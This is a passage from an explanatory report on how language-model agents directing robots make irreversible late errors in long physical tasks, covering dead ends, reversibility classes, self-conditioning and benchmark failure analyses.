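# Irreversible Late Errors by Language-Model Agents in Long Physical Tasks, and How They Are Detected

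## Long physical tasks, the agents that attempt them, and what counts as irreversible

A language-model agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and receives the result of each before choosing the next. Researchers use such agents to direct real and simulated robots through work such as storing groceries, making coffee or handling laboratory samples. These tasks take minutes and consist of many steps that depend on one another. An agent can fail near the end of a task by knocking over something it had already put in place, breaking an object it still needs, or stopping before the work is finished. Some of these errors take a few seconds to repair, while others are irreversible. Whether an error can be repaired depends on more than how bad it looks.

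In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robotic manipulation, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) attribute the difficulty to how errors carry over from one step to later ones. A robot may misread which object an instruction refers to, perform several steps competently, and fail only when it touches the wrong object. They therefore define safety to include collisions, injuries, and task states from which the robot cannot recover, even if no one is hurt.

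### How an agent acts and observes

The agent works in a loop. It receives an observation, which may be a sentence, a camera image or a reading from the robot's joints. Its language model outputs an action, the robot or simulator carries it out, and the agent receives a new observation. A run is one attempt at a task from start to end, together with the full record of its observations and actions.

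Feedback lets an agent correct only the errors that its observations reveal. In its monograph *Physical AI* (2026), the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory points out that a closed gripper does not prove that the robot is holding the object, nor does a command to close a door prove that the door is shut. The team therefore recommends that a check be able to return "unknown" as well as yes or no. A latent failure is an error that blocks no action when the agent makes it and shows its effect only later.

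Many agents choose from a list of named skills, such as "pick up the fork" or "open the cupboard", and leave the movement to a separate controller. Each skill has a set of states in which it can start, a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that moves the robot, and a rule for when to stop. SayCan, an early system of this type, combined each skill's relevance to the instruction with an estimate of its value in the robot's current situation. Inner Monologue also gave the language model reports of success or failure and descriptions of the scene to use in planning.

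A vision-language-action model (VLA), such as OpenVLA, turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements, without a menu of skills. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, presents a system in which a VLA predicts 50 commands at a time for a simulated robot, each consisting of 23 numbers. The robot carries out at most 32 of them, which takes about a second, before the model receives new images. At that rate, a six-minute household task needs more than 10,000 commands, while an agent that picks skills might need only a few dozen choices. The two designs can also be combined, as in this system, where a vision-language model tracks the overall goal and writes a corrective instruction when the VLA's movements go wrong.

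Errors are easier to find afterwards when the design produces a list of named skills, which a person can read line by line. Ten thousand rows of joint commands have no labels, so an investigator has to work from the video or the state of the objects.

The errors that can occur depend on the setting as much as on the agent. A text simulator, such as ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments, describes the world in sentences and applies each action by rule. A plate is either on the table or not, and nothing slips. BEHAVIOR, a set of simulated household tasks, uses a physics simulator, which computes how bodies touch and move, so a plate can slide, tip or fall. Real robots also have imperfect sensors and worn parts. A text simulator can therefore show whether an agent uses up a material it will need later, but it can't show a robot's elbow catching a fork unless someone has written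 a rule for that kind of contact.

### Four of five items on the table

A goal usually consists of several conditions, called subgoals, that must all hold at the same time. *Physical AI* gives the example of storing a sealed sample container in a cabinet. At the end, the container must be inside the cabinet, upright, resting on a support and free of the gripper, and the cabinet must be shut. Some instructions also restrict how the agent reaches the goal. If the container has to stay upright throughout, a photograph of the closed cabinet can't show whether it did.

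A task succeeds only if every subgoal holds when the run ends. Partial progress is the share of subgoals that hold. BEHAVIOR uses both measures and calls the average share of satisfied goal conditions the Q-score.

Suppose a robot has to set one place at a table with a fork, a knife, a glass, a napkin and a plate. It has placed everything except the plate, so its partial progress is four out of five, or 0.8.

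The robot can still fail the task in several ways. As it lowers the plate into place, its forearm may push the fork out of position. It may drop and break the plate, which was the only one left. Or it may declare the task done without ever fetching the plate. In each of these cases, four of the five conditions hold.

All three runs have the same final scores, with partial progress of 0.8 and no success, but they differ in whether the robot can still recover. The robot can fix the misplaced fork with one more movement, provided that it rechecks an item it has already marked as done. The premature announcement is also easy to correct, as long as something stops the run from ending there. Once the plate is broken, nothing the robot can do will help. *Compiling and Benchmarking Task-State Horizons for Embodied Agents* (2026) describes early stopping by agents that made substantial progress towards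 a goal and then frequently ended the run with the rest undone.

### Dead ends

Planning theory, the part of AI research that studies how to choose sequences of actions, has an exact term for the robot's position after the last plate breaks. Let P(s, π) be the probability that an agent which starts in state s and follows policy π ever reaches the goal. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, define a dead end as a state in which even the best policy has no chance:

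max over all π of P(s, π) = 0

A state s is a dead end if no available policy reaches the goal from s with positive probability. This definition is strict, so a state that leaves the robot even one chance in fifty of reaching the goal is not a dead end.

The formula does not include a time limit, but one is easy to add by treating the remaining time, battery charge or number of steps as part of the state. A half-laid table then becomes a dead end if the plate is still in the cupboard, fetching it takes a minute, and only ten seconds remain.

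A state can also be a dead end for one agent but not for another. Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, defines a state as a dead end for a particular policy if that policy has zero probability of reaching the goal from there, even if another policy could reach it. For example, if the fork has fallen under the table and the robot can bend down but its trained policy never does, the state is a dead end for that policy alone. Every policy fails if the robot is a fixed arm that cannot reach the floor.

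Experiments mostly show that the agent under test can no longer reach the goal, which is a weaker finding than that no agent could. Even the weaker finding is uncertain. If a researcher restarts an agent from the same state twenty times and it fails every time, its true success rate could still be 5 percent, because an agent with that rate would fail twenty times in a row more than a third of the time. The point of no return, meaning the step after which the measured chance of success stays at or near zero, is therefore an estimate for the agent tested.

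An agent can reach a dead end without having chosen badly. Kolobov and colleagues call dead ends avoidable if at least one policy is certain to reach the goal from the starting state, and unavoidable if every policy carries some risk of failing to reach it. A robot whose gripper occasionally drops a plate, whatever grasp it uses, faces unavoidable dead ends, and careful planning can reduce the risk but not remove it.

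### What makes an action irreversible

In *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021) call an action reversible if other actions can return the world to its original state. Their definition specifies the available actions and the states under consideration, because the same action may be reversible in one state but not in another. A robot that pushes a chair across the middle of a room can pull it back, but a chair pushed at the top of a staircase may fall before the robot can do so.

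For judging a run, an action is irreversible if the agent cannot afterwards restore what the goal requires with the actions and resources it has. This definition is more useful than one that counts every action the agent cannot fully undo, because most tasks do not require a full return to the original state. A robot that makes breakfast, for example, has to slice bread and fry an egg, and it can undo neither. An action that the agent can fully undo does not create a dead end, since whatever was possible before becomes possible again.

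The last part of that definition matters because the same broken plate can make the task impossible or leave it unaffected, depending on the goal, the available actions, and the budget. If the instruction asked only for cutlery, the breakage makes a mess but doesn't affect the task. If the goal requires a plate and the cupboard holds a spare, the robot can fetch it. A robot that has no way to open the cupboard can no longer complete the task, however many spares are inside. If the only spare is in another room, the outcome depends on whether enough time and battery charge remain for the trip.

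Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, call an action reversible within budget k if the agent can undo it at a cost of at most k. Weak reversibility requires each possible outcome of the action to have a way back that costs at most k if the recovery goes well, while strong reversibility requires a way back that costs at most k however the recovery goes.

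Their worked example is a shopping agent. Every action costs 1, except returning a shipped item, which costs 10. The agent can always undo adding an item to the cart at a cost of 1. To undo an order that has shipped, it must return the item, search again and add it to the cart again, which costs 12 if the product stays available. If the product becomes unavailable before the agent adds it, the agent must search again. This can happen any number of times, so no finite budget guarantees that the agent can undo the order.

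Robots face the same problem whenever a recovery step can fail. A robot may pick up a fallen fork on its first attempt or its sixth. This can be worse than the shopping example, because a failed grasp may push the fork further under the table and make the next attempt harder. A demonstration video of a successful recovery shows that recovery is possible, but it is little evidence that the robot can recover reliably with two minutes left.

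An action can also destroy the information needed to reverse it. Canonaco and colleagues note that if an action changes something without requiring it to have a particular value first, several different starting states may end up looking the same, and no single undo procedure can restore them all. For example, a robot that sweeps scattered cutlery into a drawer can put every piece back only if it has recorded where each one lay.

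Machine learning researchers have treated reversibility as a matter of degree before. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on risk prevention for agents that use software tools, describes earlier work in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which researchers trained models to estimate reversibility from experience, for example by learning how well an agent could reset its environment.

### The classes of action in "Revisable by Design"

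*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) offers a coarser scheme that is easier to apply. It studies software agents whose users change their minds partway through a job, and sorts actions into four classes by their effect on the world outside the agent. The table gives the paper's definitions and examples, with the table-laying robot added for comparison.

| Class | Meaning | Software examples | Table-laying robot | Cost if the action proves wrong |
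|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Leaves the world unchanged | Reading a file, querying a database | Taking a picture of the table | None |
| Reversible | Has an exact inverse | Creating a file, setting a flag | Moving the fork | The cost of the inverse, usually small |
| Compensable | Has no exact inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable | Sending an email, booking a ticket | Breaking a plate when a spare is within reach | A cost that no method can avoid |
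| Irreversible | Allows no compensation, or only at a prohibitive cost | Settling a payment, deleting unique data without a backup | Breaking the last plate | The agent cannot fully meet the request |

The most useful addition to the division between reversible and irreversible actions is the compensable class, which covers actions that cannot be fully undone but can be followed by a remedy the user accepts. A cancelled ticket may still cost a fee, and a correction does not unsend the original email, but the user can live with the result. The idea comes from databases, where the saga pattern pairs the steps of a long transaction with compensating steps that the system can run if a later one fails. Similarly, a robot that breaks a plate can finish laying the table with a spare, although the fragments remain on the floor.

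Zhai and colleagues conclude that reversibility limits an agent's flexibility, and that better planning cannot remove this limit once the agent has acted. Before then, the agent can plan to postpone an irreversible step or choose another route, and a designer can add a way to cancel. Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio, the proportion of available tools that are idempotent or reversible. The ratio is a rough guide at best to how dangerous a run will be, because it ignores how often the agent uses each tool. A robot with nine harmless skills and one that breaks plates scores 0.9 even if it uses only the one that breaks plates.

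The scheme needs care when applied to robots instead of software. Zhai and colleagues call an action idempotent only if it changes nothing, whereas in mathematics the term covers any action that has the same effect whether performed once or twice, such as switching off a lamp. Under their definition, even looking may not be idempotent for a robot, if it has to move an arm to get a clear view and the arm can hit something. Exact inverses are also rarer in a kitchen than in a file system. Reversing the arm's motion will not pick up a dropped fork, and a fork the robot puts back will lie a few millimetres from where it was. Whether the fork counts as restored depends on how much error in position the goal allows.

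Whether a robot's skill is reversible can depend on the state in which the robot uses it. "Put down the plate" is reversible in the middle of the table and potentially irreversible at the edge. A robot therefore has to judge each command together with the state in which it would carry it out, rather than rely on a list that assigns each command a fixed class.

### What the agent can take back

Zhai and colleagues distinguish an agent's context from the state of the world. The context is the text of the agent's instructions, observations and reasoning so far, on which the model bases its next output. Because the context is data, a program can always cut it back to an earlier point, but the world can return to an earlier state only as far as the agent's past actions allow.

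Whether an error is reversible hardly matters in a conversation. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) observe in *Designing for Doubt* that when a chatbot makes a false statement, the user can correct or ignore it, and nothing outside the conversation has changed. Once a model can delete records or submit forms, an error may persist whatever the model writes next. An early irreversible action also limits the corrections the agent can make for the rest of the task.

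Physical work widens the gap between the two parts. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes an embodied agent's stored state as a claim about a world that the agent can observe only in part, that changes on its own, and that no page reload will reset. If a program deletes the last few steps from the table-laying robot's context, the plate stays broken. The deletion may even do harm, because the shortened context now describes an intact plate, and the model will plan with it until a camera image shows the damage. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of recovery methods that correct an agent's context but leave the altered environment as it is.

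An agent also loses time. Zhai and colleagues treat the tokens (units of text) and minutes an agent has used as sunk costs and leave both out of its state. That is reasonable for choosing how far back to cut a software agent's context. But for a robot with a deadline or a half-empty battery, the remaining time affects whether it can still reach the goal, so it belongs in the state. A simulator can reverse even the loss of time if it has saved the earlier world, including the clock, and can restore it, which is one form of rollback. A robot in a real kitchen has no saved copy to restore, so any recovery must start with the broken plate already on the floor.

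## When in a run the error is made and when it shows

When an agent fails near the end of a run, it may have made the error then or earlier. It may face the same small risk at every step, so that a longer task gives it more chances to fail. Its risk may rise during the run, for example because one mistake makes the next more likely. Or it may have made the decisive mistake early, with no effect until a later step depended on it. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* gives the example of a robot that seems to recover successfully from a failed grasp, but now holds the object in an orientation that prevents it from placing the object later.

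These explanations call for different remedies. If the risk is constant, the agent needs more reliable steps. If mistakes lead to more mistakes, limiting the influence of the first one helps. If the effect is delayed, a check on the last few steps comes too late.

### The same risk at every step

Suppose an agent completes each step with probability p, whatever happened before, and a single error ends the task. It then completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99 percent reliability per step, a task of 100 steps succeeds 37 percent of the time, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. The other 63 percent of runs fail at the following points:

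| Steps | Share of all runs that fail here | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 22% | 35% |
| 26–50 | 17% | 27% |
| 51–75 | 13% | 21% |
| 76–100 | 10% | 16% |

Failures become rarer towards the end only because fewer runs are left to fail. A run that has completed 75 steps has a 22 percent chance of failing in the remaining 25, the same chance it had of failing in its first 25. Someone who looks only at the runs that get that far will see many late failures, even though the risk never rose.

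Under constant risk, at most a quarter of failures occur in the last quarter of a task. The share is 24 percent at 99.9 percent reliability and below 2 percent at 95 percent reliability. If 40 percent of failures fall in the last quarter, either the risk rose or some errors happened earlier than they showed.

Risk can rise late in a run without the agent getting worse. The last steps may be harder, as when a robot has to fit the final plate onto a crowded table. The agent may also have less time left for repairs. If it slips on 5 percent of steps and repairs four out of five slips, it loses 1 percent of runs per step. If it slips at the same rate near the deadline but has time to repair fewer slips, it loses more runs.

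Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the calculation round to ask how long a task can be before the success rate falls to a chosen level s. Under the same assumptions, the answer is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has a 50 percent chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9 percent, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. An improvement that barely shows in a test of single steps therefore makes tasks ten times as long feasible.

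The formula is only as accurate as the value used for p. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the language model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard file checksum, through 196 dependent tool calls. The model had to carry four numbers from each call to the next without a mistake. If each call were 99 percent reliable, it would succeed 14 percent of the time. With one provider, 34 runs produced an answer and 21 of those answers were correct, which corresponds to about 99.75 percent reliability per call.

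Another 71 runs with that provider produced no answer. If they count as failures, the success rate drops to 20 percent and the implied reliability to 99.2 percent. Some of the 71 were development runs that the researchers cut short, so the true figures probably lie between these and the higher ones. Nearly half of the 71 stopped within the first 24 calls, about twice as many as a constant risk would predict, so the excess failures in this software task came at the beginning.

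Constant risk also does not explain a later failure in the same experiment. In seven of the longer runs, the model skipped rounds 40 to 47 of MD5's 64 rounds, which it did in none of the successful runs. When the risk of an error is specific to one part of a procedure and that part comes late, the error is easy to mistake for fatigue.

The effect of an error could also be delayed. When the model copied one of the four numbers wrongly, the tools accepted it and computed correctly from the wrong input. Every later call ran normally, but the final answer was wrong.

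### Mistakes that make further mistakes likelier

A language model's context includes its own earlier outputs, and errors in those outputs may lead the model to make more errors. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and designed a task that let them separate it from other causes of failure.

In one experiment, each model had a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word and had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the result. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models got the first addition right almost every time, yet even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

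The researchers also scored each turn separately, by whether the model had correctly updated its own previous total, so an earlier mistake did not count against it again. Accuracy still fell from turn to turn, so the chance of a new error was rising.

The longer context alone could have caused the decline. To test this, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen proportion of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length alone had an effect. Accuracy fell further as the proportion of errors rose, although the length stayed the same. Length had almost no effect on much larger models, including Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

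By contrast, Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which reason at length before they answer, were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the history contained, even when every earlier answer in it was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing the text, and removing earlier reasoning from the context may let them treat each turn afresh. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect of earlier errors.

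Gemma3 12B also stayed accurate for longer when the researchers kept only the most recent turns in its context, and the effect was stronger the fewer turns they kept. This works in an adding task because the latest total is all the model needs from the past, but a robot putting away groceries also has to know which cupboard it has already filled. Asking models to check their earlier work was less useful, since the checks filled the context and introduced new mistakes.

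Later tests make it doubtful that reasoning solves the problem in general. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 proprietary and open-weight models on eight reasoning tasks with failed attempts in their contexts. Performance fell by 10 to 20 percent, and the new answers contained errors similar in structure to the old ones. Neither outside feedback nor a successful check by the model itself removed the effect. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports a similar pattern in ten frontier and open-weight models, which were more likely to repeat failures when their contexts contained more of them. Training on examples with artificial errors made models considerably more robust, though not immune.

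A difference between the two kinds of experiment may explain part of the disagreement. In the adding task, the old errors were in earlier sums, and the model could do the next sum correctly without looking at them. In the other kind, the model sees a failed attempt at the same problem, which contains a wrong answer it could repeat. A robot retrying a failed grasp is closer to the second case.

Deleting the failed attempt also has a drawback. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), which studies small models that repeat a tool call they have just seen fail, points out that clearing the context also removes the diagnosis of what went wrong. Pai and Xian found an even stronger dependence on past text. When they removed gpt-oss-120b's earlier reasoning from its context, its success rate collapsed. When they put the same words back as ordinary messages, the model still failed, usually within the first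 12 to 24 calls. How much history an agent should keep thus depends on the model and on what the task requires it to remember.

This evidence doesn't establish how often self-conditioning ruins physical tasks. The nearest evidence comes from ALFWorld, a text simulator of household chores. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs that other researchers had annotated and judged that about 48 percent resembled self-conditioning, mostly because the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. This criterion is loose because an agent may also repeat an action when it has no better idea, and nobody tested whether the agents would have done better if the histories of these runs had been replaced.

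*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that errors accumulated over long explorations of text environments. A graph of accumulated errors rises even when the risk of error is constant, so evidence that the risk is rising has to come from the error rate among runs that are still going.

### Longer plans for two robot arms

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduced HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks in stages to find where agents fail. It covers 3,132 runs across websites, operating systems, databases and robots. Only 135 of the runs, about 4 percent, involve robots, and 57 of those succeeded.

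The robot tasks take place in a physics simulator with two arms and three coloured cubes. The model receives the positions of the cubes and a list of four actions: return to the starting pose, move a gripper to a position, close a gripper, and open a gripper. It then writes the whole plan, which the simulator executes.

GPT-5 models succeeded on 93 percent of attempts at the shortest tasks. With more subtasks, their success rate fell to 41, 26 and then 7 percent. Claude 4's rate fell from 96 percent to 26, 11 and then 4 percent. Both rates fell most at the first increase in task length. The samples are small. The rates are consistent with 27 attempts at each length, in which case 7 percent would be two successes and 4 percent would be one.

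This decline is much steeper than repeating the same risk would produce. If every added subtask were as reliable as the shortest tasks were for GPT-5, even a chain of ten would succeed 46 percent of the time. One published failure suggests that the extra risk came from joining the subtasks. The plan has the right arm pick up a cube, then move to another cube and close the gripper again without putting the first one down. That mistake is not possible in a task with only one cube.

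The result provides little evidence about risk that rises during a run, because the model never saw the effects of its actions. It had no failed grasp in its context to imitate and no chance to correct one. The model made every planning error before the arms moved, but each error showed only when the simulator reached the faulty line.

Wang and colleagues had a language model assign failures to seven categories, after checking it against a human annotator on 40 runs. The model classed 94.9 percent of the robot failures as planning errors. The set-up also explains much of this result, since an agent whose only job is to write a plan will fail mostly at planning.

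Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer. Planning errors were the most common type in every domain, and exceeding the available memory accounted for 18 percent of the GPT models' failures but only 2 percent of Claude's. However, these figures compare domains and models, not short tasks with long ones. They show that such failures are common, but not whether their share grows with task length.

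The benchmark's closest category to self-conditioning covers small errors that build on one another. It accounted for 0.1 percent of failures on operating systems and none elsewhere. The process may be rare, or the labelling method may undercount it, since a judge that looks for the cause nearest to the failure will seldom choose a category that describes a whole chain of causes.

### Fifteen runs in a simulated hospital

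*HospitalBench* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that do see the results of their actions. It simulates hospital chores, each made up of five sub-tasks in sequence, and each sub-task starts from the state the previous one left. If the robot parks a trolley a few centimetres off its mark, it must adjust every later grasp on that trolley to match. The model uses camera images to choose skills such as "pick" or "open drawer", and a controller carries them out.

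The first results, from November 2026, cover 15 of 60 planned runs. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra each made five runs, spread over three chores. After sub-tasks 1 to 5, the numbers of runs still going were 15, 8, 4, 2 and 2. Dividing each number by the one before it gives the pass rate among the runs that reached that sub-task, and the results for individual runs allow the same calculation for each chore:

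| Sub-task | All runs | Instrument count | Admission paperwork | Infusion alarm round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (with guidance) | 15 of 15 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| 2 | 8 of 15 (53%) | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 3 |
| 3 | 4 of 8 (50%) | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 | none reached it |
| 4 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 2 of 3 | 0 of 1 | none reached it |
| 5 | 2 of 2 (100%) | 2 of 2 | none reached it | none reached it |

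The drop after the first sub-task means little, because the instructions for the first sub-task specify which calls to make. After that, there are too few runs to establish either the apparent constant risk of about one half or the improvement that seems to follow it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the pass rate runs from 27 to 79 percent at the second sub-task and from 7 to 93 percent at the fourth. If the true pass rate at the fourth were only 25 percent, there would still be about a one in four chance that at least two of the four runs would pass.

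The overall rates mix different chores, so more runs of the same kind would not be enough. Four of the eight runs that reached the third sub-task passed it, including all three on the instrument count but only one of the five on the paperwork. Both runs that completed all five sub-tasks were on the instrument count. Because runs on hard chores end early, the later sub-tasks are reached mostly by runs on easier chores. This can make an agent look more reliable as a run goes on, even if its risk of error is rising on every chore. To separate this effect from a real change in risk, a researcher would have to repeat each chore many times and also run the later sub-tasks on their own from a clean start. Jena and colleagues plan such a comparison but have not yet reported one.

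Individual runs are more informative about delayed effects. In the instrument count, a card in the first picture shows which of two pairs of forceps the surgeon wants to keep. The agent must take back the other pair in the second sub-task, when the picture is no longer in its context. An agent that didn't write down which pair to keep at once no longer has the information it needs, although it can complete the first sub-task without it. Three of six runs failed at this point, and in two of them the robot took the pair it should have left. Opus 5.5 gripped the wrong forceps cleanly, 0.2 centimetres from the joint, so its handling was not the problem. Forgetting could explain these results, but a simple preference for the curved forceps would produce almost the same ones, since four of the five pairs that agents picked up were curved.

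The benchmark also measured how far the robot's estimate of its own position had drifted from its true position by the end of a run. The error ranged from 0.4 to 43.2 centimetres, with a median of 6.7. Because each run has only one reading, the data don't show when the error arose or whether it grew during the run. Growing drift would be a straightforward physical reason for rising risk.

After 168 of 189 failed calls, the agents tried a different call next. Only 50 of the failures led to a call that worked in a sub-task the agent eventually passed. In five runs, the same tool error recurred until the agent ran out of calls, up to 38 times in one run.

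HospitalBench ends a run at the first failed sub-task, so it cannot show an agent returning to finished work later in the chain and disturbing it.

### How much was complete when household runs failed

BEHAVIOR, the set of simulated household tasks, lets a run continue after a mistake and counts the goal conditions that hold at the end. The published scores do not include the time of each failure. They do make it possible to calculate how much of the goal was in place, on average, when a run failed. A successful run scores 1, so if S is the success rate and f the average share of conditions met in failed runs, then

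Q-score = S + (1 − S) × f

*Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) describes the system that won the 2025 challenge. The system had a Q-score of 0.26 and completed 11 percent of its runs on the public test, so its failed runs ended with about 17 percent of the conditions met on average. For the next four teams, that share was only 5 or 6 percent. The 2026 system in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* reached a Q-score of 0.64 and a success rate of 45 percent on a larger set of tasks, so its failed runs met about 34 percent of the conditions.

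The typical failed run was therefore not close to complete when it ended. However, f is an average, and it could be 34 percent if a third of failed runs were almost complete and the rest had achieved nothing. It can also understate how far a run got, because a robot that fills a shelf and then knocks everything off it scores no better than one that never started.

These systems are vision-language-action models or derive from them. Larchenko and colleagues removed the language input from theirs because it had only 50 fixed tasks to perform, but their findings are still relevant to when errors occur. They concluded that duration was not a fundamental obstacle. Longer tasks have more steps and are harder to finish, but partial success was still quite achievable. When the robot never completed a task, they usually found one step that demanded great precision, or a sequence slightly beyond the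 model's ability. This is more consistent with a risk that varies by step than with one that rises over time.

The causes of failure were also labelled in 15 of the 50 tasks. Clumsy grasping and releasing accounted for about a third of failures. Other runs failed because the robot did things in the wrong order or stopped too early. Less often, it made such a mess that the task became impossible, or a failed grasp left an object beyond its reach. The time limit, twice the average time a human operator needed, can also make an early problem show late. A robot that spends minutes on a difficult grasp may carry out every later step correctly and still run out of time.

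The winning system also had a physical counterpart to self-conditioning, in which one mistake made later ones more likely by changing the state of the world, with no text involved. It was trained only on successful demonstrations, so when the gripper closed on empty air, the robot was in a situation its training had hardly covered, and it often froze. Larchenko and colleagues added a rule that reopened the gripper if it was closed at a stage where it had never been closed in training. In a small test of 39 runs on 13 tasks, this multiplied the Q-score by 2.2.

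There is less evidence from real robots. The group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University also had a robot make pour-over coffee, which takes about four minutes, and studied what happened after failures at two steps that involve handling the filter. When the original model tried again, it completed the steps in 14 and 8 of 100 trials. With an added component that considered its preceding movements, it completed them in 94 and 82. Because these trials start from a failure, they do not measure how often whole runs fail or at which point. They do show that most of the failures were recoverable, even though the original model seldom recovered.

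## Repeating or disturbing work that was already finished

An agent can undo a finished subgoal by forgetting that it is done and acting on it again. For example, a robot that has already laid the fork may pick it up and look for somewhere to put it. An agent can also undo a subgoal by accident while doing something else, as when the robot's forearm pushes the fork aside while its hand lowers the plate. Better memory helps with the first error but not the second, because the robot can correctly remember laying the fork without knowing that it has since moved.

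### Acting on a finished subgoal again

Some repeated actions do more harm than others. Closing a drawer that is already closed changes nothing, but taking a mug out of a cabinet to put it back gives the robot another chance to drop it. Some repeats are irreversible. *AGM* (Gao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studied counting tasks, such as putting exactly three blue cubes and two green ones in a bin. It treats a cube as unrecoverable once the gripper has released it into the bin, so the robot can't correct the count after adding one cube too many.

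Language models plan redundant steps even before a task starts, when there is no completed work to forget. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gave 18 models, all now at least two years old, descriptions of the starting state and had them plan household tasks in two simulators. It counted an "additional step" when a plan set out to achieve something that was already true, such as plugging in a washing machine that was plugged in from the start. Depending on the model, 10 to 34 percent of subgoal plans contained such a step in the VirtualHome simulator, compared with 0 to 7 percent in BEHAVIOR. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the starting conditions, since more of the goals in VirtualHome are already met at the beginning.

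Most of these redundant steps did no damage. Claude 3 Sonnet had the highest rate, 34 percent, yet 86 percent of its plans in VirtualHome ran to the end. A redundant command does less harm in a symbolic simulator because it doesn't send a real arm back among objects that are already in place.

Newer models also return to completed work while controlling a robot. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Glimpse of Training VLMs as Foundation Models for Robotic Manipulation*, trained a vision-language model called nanoAstra on more than 5,000 hours of robot recordings. At every turn, the model writes a short description of its progress and then a few movement commands. In one simulated run, the robot had to put a can in a basket and lift the basket. The can was in the basket by turn 2, but at turn 6 the model's progress description went back to the can. The model moved on to the basket at turn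 14, switched to an unrelated shoe at turn 35, and ran out of turns without lifting the basket.

The model's input included a history of the interaction as well as the current image. Guo and colleagues suggest that explicitly tracking completed subtasks could help. They don't report how often this kind of failure occurs. nanoAstra succeeded in 17.8 percent of 500 runs on this benchmark, and they illustrate two of the roughly 410 failures.

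*Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation* (Dey, Van Gool and Paudel, 2026) reports a larger set of failures. The agent combines a vision-language model that plans, a learned policy that grasps and releases objects, and geometric routines that carry them. It failed in 231 of 352 runs on simulated tasks with one to ten subgoals. In some of the failures, the agent handled objects whose subgoals were already satisfied. Dey and colleagues count these errors together with choosing the wrong container and placing objects in the wrong order, and give no separate figure. The whole group was smaller than the groups for manipulation and perception errors, so repeated work was probably not the main cause of the agent's failures.

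A slow planner can cause a robot to repeat finished work even if the planner's memory is perfect. In another version of the same agent, the robot keeps working while the planner prepares its next plan. On one benchmark, the typical plan was almost ten seconds old when it arrived, so the robot may already have finished some of the operations in it. The software therefore compares each new plan with a log of completed operations and deletes any matches from the plan.

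Dey and colleagues publish a message from one run that shows how a plan can target work that is already finished. The task was to put all the oranges on a plate. While the robot was holding one orange, its queue contained an instruction to pick up another, at a point about a centimetre from an orange that the perception system had located on the plate. The planner received the queued instruction and that orange's location together, along with a standing instruction never to pick up an object already in its destination.

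### Breaking a finished subgoal as a side effect

A plan can undo its own results even if every action works as intended. In one of the BEHAVIOR tasks in *Embodied Agent Interface*, plywood board 78 has to end up next to board 79, and board 79 next to board 80. The models' plan first moved 78 next to 79, then moved 79 next to 80. The second move took 79 away from 78, so the first condition no longer held.

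The same two moves would have worked in the opposite order, as would leaving 79 where it was and bringing 80 to it. A program can catch this kind of error before the robot moves by simulating the plan and checking after each step whether the conditions achieved earlier still hold. The notation the models used for subgoals does not help them avoid this error. It can express that one condition should become true after another, but Li and colleagues did not include an operator for a condition that must stay true from then on.

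Other side effects don't appear in any plan, because they come from physical contact. *Alignment Drives Reuse* (2026) describes a kitchen task in which GPT-6 Astra, controlling a robot arm, had to steam an onion in a microwave. The onion was already in the bowl, and the gripper was holding the bowl. As the robot moved the bowl into the microwave, the gripper lost its hold, and the onion ended up on the turntable and the bowl on the floor. The paper notes that a gripper can reach its target position while dropping what it carries.

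Collisions can also disturb finished work. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), a robot system failed in 53 of 100 household runs, and 47 of those failures came from manipulation. The main kinds of manipulation failure included collisions that disrupted the scene, misplaced objects and dropped objects. The paper does not separate collisions with finished work from collisions with objects the robot had yet to handle.

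### Why the exposure grows with progress

A robot that has finished nothing has nothing to disturb, and every completed subgoal adds something that a later movement can break. A simple calculation shows how quickly this adds up. Suppose a task has K subgoals of L steps each. At every step, each finished subgoal has the same small probability q of being disturbed. Call one finished subgoal facing one step an exposure. While the robot works on its first subgoal there are no exposures, during the second there are L, during the third 2L, and so on. The total is

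E = L × K(K − 1) / 2

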